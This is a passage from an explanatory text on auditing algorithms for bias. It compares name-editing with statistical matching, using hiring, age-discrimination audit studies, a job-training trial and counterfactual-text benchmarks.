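Suppose a hiring model subtracts 1 point for a woman's name and 4 points for a career break. Among equally qualified applicants, 50% of women and 10% of men have had a break. An auditor who edits only the name finds a gap of −1. One who matches men and women on qualifications finds

−1 + (0.5 − 0.1) × (−4) = −2.6,

because the matched gap includes the penalty that women incur through career breaks. Matching on career breaks as well would bring it back to −1. But the figure of −2.6 is correct only if the records contain every relevant qualification. If the women also held certificates that raised their scores by an average of 0.5 points, and the auditor had no record of them, the matched gap would be −2.1. The edit would still give exactly −1, since the certificates stay in the application.

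The auditor could also edit the career break, but would need a causal model, like the one used for the modelled loan applicants, to decide which women would have had no break if they had been men. Editing only some details can also make an application implausible, for example by combining a man's name with a career spent in women's organisations. The system may then react to the mismatch instead of the name.

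Removing the name from a résumé leaves other proxies in place. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that language models infer applicants' social and cultural background from anonymized résumés. Besides indicating race or sex, a name may suggest social class.

The result also depends on how the audit signals group membership. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group changed the size and even the direction of the apparent bias. It also describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them had about as large an effect as changing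 the names. An audit that uses one set of names in one format can therefore easily miss a bias or overstate it.

### Fairness methods tested on an audit study

*The Illusion of Fairness*, presented by Sariola, Button and colleagues at the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, uses an earlier audit study of age discrimination to test methods for making hiring algorithms fairer. For that study, researchers sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The researchers had given the age groups comparable qualifications, so without discrimination their callback rates should have been equal.

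The experiment shows the average effect of age but not which applicants it affected. To estimate that, Sariola and colleagues gave each résumé a "virtual twin", a copy that differs only in age. Employers never saw the twins, so the team trained a random forest on the real callbacks and used it to predict how employers would have treated both versions. They then altered the callback records that age seemed to have influenced most, until the two age groups had equal callback rates.

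They used the altered records to test a common remedy, deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until callback rates are equal. They measured the false positive rate, the share of applicants without a callback whom the model would have called back. When judged against employers' actual decisions, a random forest trained this way had a false positive rate 3.1 percentage points higher for older applicants. When judged against the altered records, the rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants with the random forest and 9.5 points higher with a neural network.

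A model can therefore look fair when the auditor treats biased decisions as the correct answers. The sizes of these gaps are less certain, because the altered records are estimates. The random forest trained on the original data had an AUC of only 0.576, so callbacks were hard to predict from these résumés, and the choice of which records to alter must often have been wrong.

### Tests of matching against a known answer

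Sariola and colleagues did not test whether matching recovers the experimental result, though their data would allow it. No published study appears to have run this test for an audit of an algorithm. In one experiment, they deleted records until 90% of younger applicants and only 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. An auditor could match the remaining applicants on Spanish and their other qualifications, and check whether the original gap of about 4.6 points returned. Repeating the match without Spanish would show how much one unrecorded qualification can bias the estimate. In *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems*, Sariola (2025) proposes future work on approximating the findings of audit studies without an experiment, starting with judges' bail decisions.

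Economists have made this comparison for a 1970s job-training programme, and *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the results. The programme randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to training. In 1986 Robert LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys and found that the regression methods of the time often gave large negative effects where the trial had found positive ones. The survey groups were hardly comparable, since their men had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used propensity scores on a subset of the trial's men and came close to the trial's own estimate for that subset, an effect of $1,794.

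Imbens and Xu find that modern methods give similar estimates once the groups overlap. But the methods generally failed placebo tests, which estimate an effect where none is possible, such as on earnings before the training began. So the groups probably still differed in unrecorded ways, and an estimate close to the trial's may have been partly luck. Auditors can run a similar check by leaving one qualification out of the matching and testing whether members and comparators differ on it.

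Two other studies compare matching directly with editing, using texts whose counterfactual versions are available. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the service, and tested how well each method predicted the change's effect on a model's rating. Edits by a language model had an average error of 0.30, where 0 is perfect, and the best matching method had an error of 0.52. Matching on a propensity score did worse than choosing a review at random (0.70 against 0.66). A likely reason is lack of overlap, since a review usually states whether the service was good, so reviews of good and bad service rarely have similar propensity scores. The test also measured errors for individual reviews, whereas propensity scores balance groups.

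In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) obtained the opposite result with artificial texts that included job applications. They specified how characteristics such as gender affect education and work experience, and had a language model write each application from the resulting profile. To create a counterfactual, they changed one characteristic, recalculated everything that depended on it and generated the text again. For the job applications, the best matching method had an error of 0.35, compared with 0.52 for editing by a language model.

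Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they edit much as people do. In the job applications, the editing model had to predict how a change of gender would alter someone's career, and its predictions didn't follow the simulation's rules. Matching could use other applications that did. The winning method matched on features a model had learned for predicting the applicant's quality, not on a propensity score. These errors are averages over changes to every characteristic, including experience and education, so they don't show how well either method measures bias against a particular group.

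### Choosing between editing and matching

| | Editing | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to submit applications | Records of past cases, their group and their results |
| What the auditor holds equal | Everything in the application except the edited signal | Recorded covariates, and only approximately |
| What the method can miss | Proxies left unedited | Unrecorded differences, and members without comparators |
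| Who the result describes | Applications that may never occur | Real people who have comparators |

An auditor with both kinds of access can use one method to interpret the other. If changing the name has no effect but equally qualified men and women still receive different scores, the system must be responding to something else in the applications. The auditor can then edit the remaining differences one at a time to find which ones affect the score, and ask whether the employer has a good reason to use them.

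Relabelling a tribal village would not have changed its predicted poverty in the Indian maps, because the models received only night-time light, latitude and longitude. Kondmann and Zhu could have edited the light instead, but they would have needed to know how bright the village would have been if its residents had belonged to another community. They used the comparison villages to estimate that. They also wanted to compare prediction errors, which required recorded poverty rates that the comparison villages had and an edited village would have lacked.
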